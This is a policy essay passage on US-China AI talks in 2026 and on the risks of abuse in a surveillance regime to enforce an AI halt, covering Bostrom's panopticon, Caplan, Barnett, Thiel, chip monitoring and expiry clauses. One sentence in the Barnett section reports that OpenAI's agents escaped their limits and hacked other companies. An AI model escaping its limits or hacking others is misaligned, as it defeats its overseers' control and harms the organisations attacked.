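Both governments now talk about the risks of AI at the highest level. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold talks, which Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. At the September summit in Washington, the two leaders established a regular dialogue and agreed on the incident channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

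During the same week, on 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting on AI and international security. The council could give an agreement legal force, but only if neither the United States nor China used its veto.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents, and he wanted to avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

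After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites China's official news agency.

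None of these steps limits what either country may build. They resemble the early stages that Scher and colleagues suggest, but that plan would also have the two governments start tracking chips. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is easy to make when neither side can check it.

The United States opposes slowing down. In Shenzhen Trump said that it opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was to keep its own laboratories at the frontier, a view on which a halt would be a form of disarmament.

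China's government takes loss of control more seriously in public but is no more in favour of a halt. When American executives called for slower development in September, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day he said safeguards needed to be strengthened promptly so that AI does not get out of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

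Chinese advisers were still rejecting a slowdown in December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology.

The two governments would have trouble agreeing even on a forum. A two-member council, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would avoid the United Nations but still impose the kind of limits Trump rejects. It would also require China to drop its stated preference for a body open to every country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely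 for the foreseeable future". His forecast is reasonable as long as both governments believe the benefits of building superintelligence outweigh the dangers.

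## The danger of abuse and permanence in a surveillance regime

If the United States and China ever accepted a monitoring regime strong enough to bind them both, its powers could also be misused. Critics fear that governments would use those powers against their own citizens, or that an authority created for a temporary halt would be impossible to remove afterward.

### Bostrom's urn

Much of this debate goes back to a thought experiment in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

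Nick Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep such a simple method secret for long, or round up all the glass and metal. Among billions of people, there would probably be hundreds willing to destroy a city.

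Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world works now:

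- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He sees little hope in changing people's motives, since a single exception might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He thinks stopping all technological development would itself be catastrophic, though he favours slowing the most dangerous kinds. That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

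Whether mass surveillance is the right remedy depends on who can do the damage. If people could make a bomb out of glass and metal, the police would have to catch them before they acted. In a note, Bostrom describes a different danger in the race to superintelligence, where a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. The main remedy for that danger is cooperation between powerful states, and he says stronger domestic surveillance might even make conflicts between states worse. His case for mass surveillance would therefore apply to AI only once a great many people could build a dangerous system.

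The economist Robin Hanson replied in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see data showing that small groups can do more harm than they used to with guns, germs or hacking, and he warned against designing policy around unlikely extremes. The lack of a trend is weak evidence about a catastrophic technology that nobody has invented yet, but it is a good reason to ask for specific evidence about a technology before building institutions to contain it.

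### The high-tech panopticon

To show what extremely effective policing might look like, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the video and audio in real time. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the ways people could use such a system.

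He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of global output. The total would be about $1.1 trillion a year for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. The $140 figure is the price at which the system would become affordable, and he does not claim that anyone could build it for that today. He thinks the system might still save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes.

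A panopticon would take years to build, but a black ball might give only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore discusses building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez that such a system would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. But Bostrom also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

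He also worries that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion, let an intolerant majority control every part of life, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government would be a single point of failure. If an extreme ideology captured it, no other country would be left to show that people could live differently.

Readers sometimes mistake Bostrom's discussion of global surveillance for a recommendation. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* called it his plan, until a reader objected and its author conceded the point. Bostrom says his hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He does not say whether they do, and he regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking equipment and checking the backgrounds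 of staff in certain biology laboratories.

### Chip clusters, researchers and everyone with a computer

An AI monitoring regime could be far less intrusive than the panopticon, depending on whom it watched.

| What the regime watches | What it would observe | Whose privacy it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Large chip clusters | Where the chips are, how they are connected, how much power they use, and enough about their work to rule out banned training | Mainly the owners and their staff, but also customers if inspectors could read the data |
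| AI researchers | What they study, teach and publish, who pays them, and possibly where they live | Thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, and people in neighbouring fields |
| Everyone with a computer | What programs people run at home and what they ask AI models to do | Billions of people |

Monitoring clusters is much like inspecting chemical plants. A high compute limit would mainly affect large companies and governments, but the 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would also cover universities and small firms.

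The same draft would monitor researchers. This would affect far fewer people than watching every computer, but the threat to liberty is out of proportion to their number, because officials would decide what scientists may teach and publish. Scher and colleagues do not propose watching everyone with a computer, though that could become necessary if a dangerous model became cheap enough to train at home. Even then, officials would have to inspect people's computers but would have no reason to film them at home.

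Monitoring AI chips could intrude on privacy more than the uranium controls that supporters of chip controls often cite as a precedent. Governments can track uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it produces, but hospitals, banks and film studios use AI chips directly, often for private work. Sensors that detect training without reading any data reduce this problem, though inspectors would have to look more closely whenever a sensor raised an alarm.

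### Whether tyranny could become permanent

Totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in less than a century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. The worst of them did not last long. Hitler's Reich fell after less than thirteen years, the Soviet government killed far fewer people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether this was an accident.

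In an extract from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can manage the succession of its leaders. As long as freer countries exist, such a regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad can destroy their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to keep up with and could shut out such influences. Caplan therefore regards any movement towards world government as the great political danger.

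He puts the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he admits that this involves guesswork. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century. He is particularly frightened by the possibility that exaggerated fears of doom will persuade countries to unite. But he also wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. Of the threats in the book, which included AI, only nuclear war worried him at the time. His warning about exaggerated fears has less force for anyone who thinks the danger from AI is real.

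The draft by Scher and colleagues would not create a world government. The United States and China would keep separate armies and economies, and either could veto the other's proposals. Each would still face the outside rival that Caplan considers so important, though smaller countries would have little influence over either.

*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the institutions needed to enforce a pause would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. It refers to Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher) for a fuller discussion. Matthew Barnett argues that a country that broke a long pause could become immensely rich, so holding every country to it would probably take a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. As chips and methods improved, that government would have to police smaller and smaller projects. Barnett suspects that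 after a few decades only a global police state could enforce the pause.

Barnett also expects governments to keep extending a pause meant to be temporary, because developers could not prove that a new system was safe. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a permanent phase-out. He would accept even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence came close to showing this. Writing in 2023, he relied partly on GPT-4's good grasp of human morality. OpenAI's agents have since escaped their limits and hacked other companies, so good answers in conversation now look like weaker evidence of safe behaviour.

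Barnett's prediction assumes that governments would keep tightening the rules, but they might give up instead. If voters had to choose between ending the halt and letting officials search their home computers, many would end the halt. An overly burdensome regime would then be more likely to collapse than to become totalitarian. This is reassuring in normal times but less so after a disaster. Bostrom thinks that if people with homemade nuclear weapons had destroyed a few cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

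Some opponents of strict chip controls argue that they could raise the overall risk of an irreversible catastrophe. Whoever controlled the world's AI chips would have enormous power and could use it to stay in office indefinitely. The danger is greater when democracies are already weakening. A permanent tyranny might be as bad as extinction, or worse if it caused great suffering.

Whether the risk of tyranny is worth taking depends on how likely extinction is without the regime. Suppose a regime would halve the chance of extinction but add a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of extinction is 20%, the regime would remove ten percentage points of risk and add two. If it is 2%, the regime would remove one point and add two, increasing the total risk. The chance of tyranny should be much lower for a regime that inspects a thousand data centres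 than for one that inspects everyone's computer.

### Peter Thiel's political version

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes a similar argument in religious terms. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024, he says people would accept a world state if they were frightened enough of nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI. Its leader would promise peace and safety, as the Antichrist does in the Bible. Thiel says applying Bostrom's argument to AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". A world state would have no outside check, and its citizens could not move away to escape high taxes. He wants people to look for a way to avoid both catastrophe and a world state.

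The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also warns that under a world government nobody could "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. A worldwide AI agreement would take away that freedom only from people who wanted to do banned research or train large models. That would still be a real loss, because a scientist who thought the ban was a mistake could not continue the work elsewhere.

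Thiel's language has become harsher. Reason (2025) reports that in lectures that year he named Yudkowsky and Bostrom among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. In a conversation quoted in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he said that "global compute governance", an idea he attributed to RAND, sounded even worse than the danger it was meant to address. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes an essay in which Thiel and a co-author present the Antichrist as a well-meaning administrator who speaks the language of safety. On this view, campaigners for AI moratoriums are unknowingly building the institutions such a ruler would need.

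Lichtenberg objects that these ideas suit Thiel's business interests, since Palantir benefits from light regulation of surveillance. He adds that honest debate about AI rules is impossible if their supporters are cast as servants of the Antichrist. Reason notes that the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that Palantir's technology could be the Antichrist's tool.

Thiel's financial interests do not make him wrong. Frightened people often accept powers they would otherwise reject, and Caplan made the same point without appealing to theology. But Thiel treats Bostrom's thought experiment as a plan, and he assumes too quickly that controlling AI means recording every keystroke. AI computing could also be monitored with a power meter outside a data centre, which records no keystrokes.

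### Limiting what inspectors learn

Anthony Aguirre expects a compute cap to need the cooperation of only a few companies, and he also wants to limit what inspectors learn from them. In Keep the Future Human, he proposes that monitored clusters send out only measurements of their activity and that inspectors have no direct access to data or models. Anyone could examine the monitoring software to check that it recorded nothing else.

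This reply is convincing for the high limit Aguirre proposes, at least at first. But if the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to come down to 10²⁴, the figure in Scher and colleagues' draft, in a little over six years, or in three years at the tenfold rate. Aguirre accepts that his regime would come to cover smaller clusters, and perhaps single chips, as hardware improved. He recommends it partly to gain time.

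Over several decades, a government might also want to collect more data. A sealed device that gives one yes-or-no answer a day reveals little, but a new government could order a software update that made it report everything it measured. A network tap that stores only fingerprints of the data could begin storing the data itself. A sensor that cannot read private information is therefore safer than one programmed not to read it. A power meter, for example, may reveal how busy a site is, but no government could use it to read a customer's messages.

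Aguirre also suggests digital licences for chips. These do poorly on the same test, because a government could withhold them from a newspaper or an opposition party that relied on AI.

### Sharing control

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" to limit the risk of abuse. The surveillance system would operate only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He thinks good design and cryptography might make it both effective and fairly hard to abuse, but does not say how likely this is.

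Suppose that each party has a 1% chance per year of coming under a government that would abuse the system, and that such a government never loses power. Over 30 years, any one party has about a 26% chance of coming under such a government. If abuse requires every party's consent and their chances are independent, the risk of abuse falls to about 7% with two parties and 2% with three.

The chances would not be independent, since the same war or AI disaster could bring ruthless leaders to power in several countries. China, one of the two members in Scher and colleagues' draft, is already a one-party state with extensive domestic surveillance. Anyone who thinks its government would abuse the system can rely only on the American veto.

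A veto protects people only if its holder wants to use it, and the United States and China might instead agree to keep advanced AI from everyone else, or to hide an accident that embarrassed them both. The temptation could be greatest at the end of the halt, when a single, globally monitored project would develop superintelligence in the scenario Scher and colleagues imagine. Whoever ran that project might gain far more power than any inspector had during the halt.

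More members would make such a bargain harder, which is an argument for the 15-member council in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft. But if each member could block a decision, the regime might be too slow to stop a real violation. One solution is to let a few members order an inspection of a data centre but require many more to agree before anyone can search homes, question researchers or switch off chips.

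### Expiry clauses

Governments could set the regime's powers to expire on a fixed date unless renewed. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that governments gain powers during emergencies and later give up only some. The American Patriot Act fits that pattern. Congress passed it after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but then made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly renewed another, which the National Security Agency secretly used to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013, and the provision finally expired in 2020.

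An expiry date can also work as intended. The inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in their 1987 missile treaty ended on schedule in 2001.

The difference probably arose because both governments had foreign inspectors on their own soil and would have had to accept more of them to continue, while the members of Congress who renewed the Patriot Act were voting mainly on the surveillance of other people. If the same holds for AI, monitoring of large clusters is the least likely kind to outlast its purpose, because powerful companies and armies would want it to end. Monitoring of researchers would be more likely to last, because researchers have much less influence and the agency watching them would have staff and a budget to defend.

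Frequent expiry dates, however, would make a halt of several decades hard to sustain. Suppose the United States and China each have a 95% chance of agreeing to any renewal, independently of each other. An agreement renewed every five years would need five renewals to last 30 years, and would have about a 60% chance of lasting that long. With annual renewals, the chance would be only 5%.

Governments could avoid this problem by setting different expiry rules for different powers. The limits on large clusters could stay in force until the parties agreed to lift them, while powers over researchers would lapse every few years unless each country's legislature renewed them. Requiring officials to remove monitoring equipment when the halt ends would also make it harder for a later government to restart the surveillance quietly.

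Somebody would still have to judge whether the danger had passed. The draft would forbid publishing banned research, so outsiders might be unable to challenge officials who said the halt was still necessary. Howard Morland, who wrote the hydrogen-bomb article that the American government tried to suppress in 1979, made a similar complaint about nuclear secrecy. Bostrom quotes his view that letting a few experts declare topics off limits helps the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

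The biologists who suspended some genetic-engineering experiments in 1974 met the following year to agree on safety rules, and the work resumed. They understood the research, discussed the risks fairly openly and wanted to go back to their laboratories. The officials in charge of an AI halt, however, might lose their jobs when it ended. The decision on whether to end it should therefore depend partly on scientists who do not work for the regime but can see its secret research and report publicly on whether the halt is still needed.
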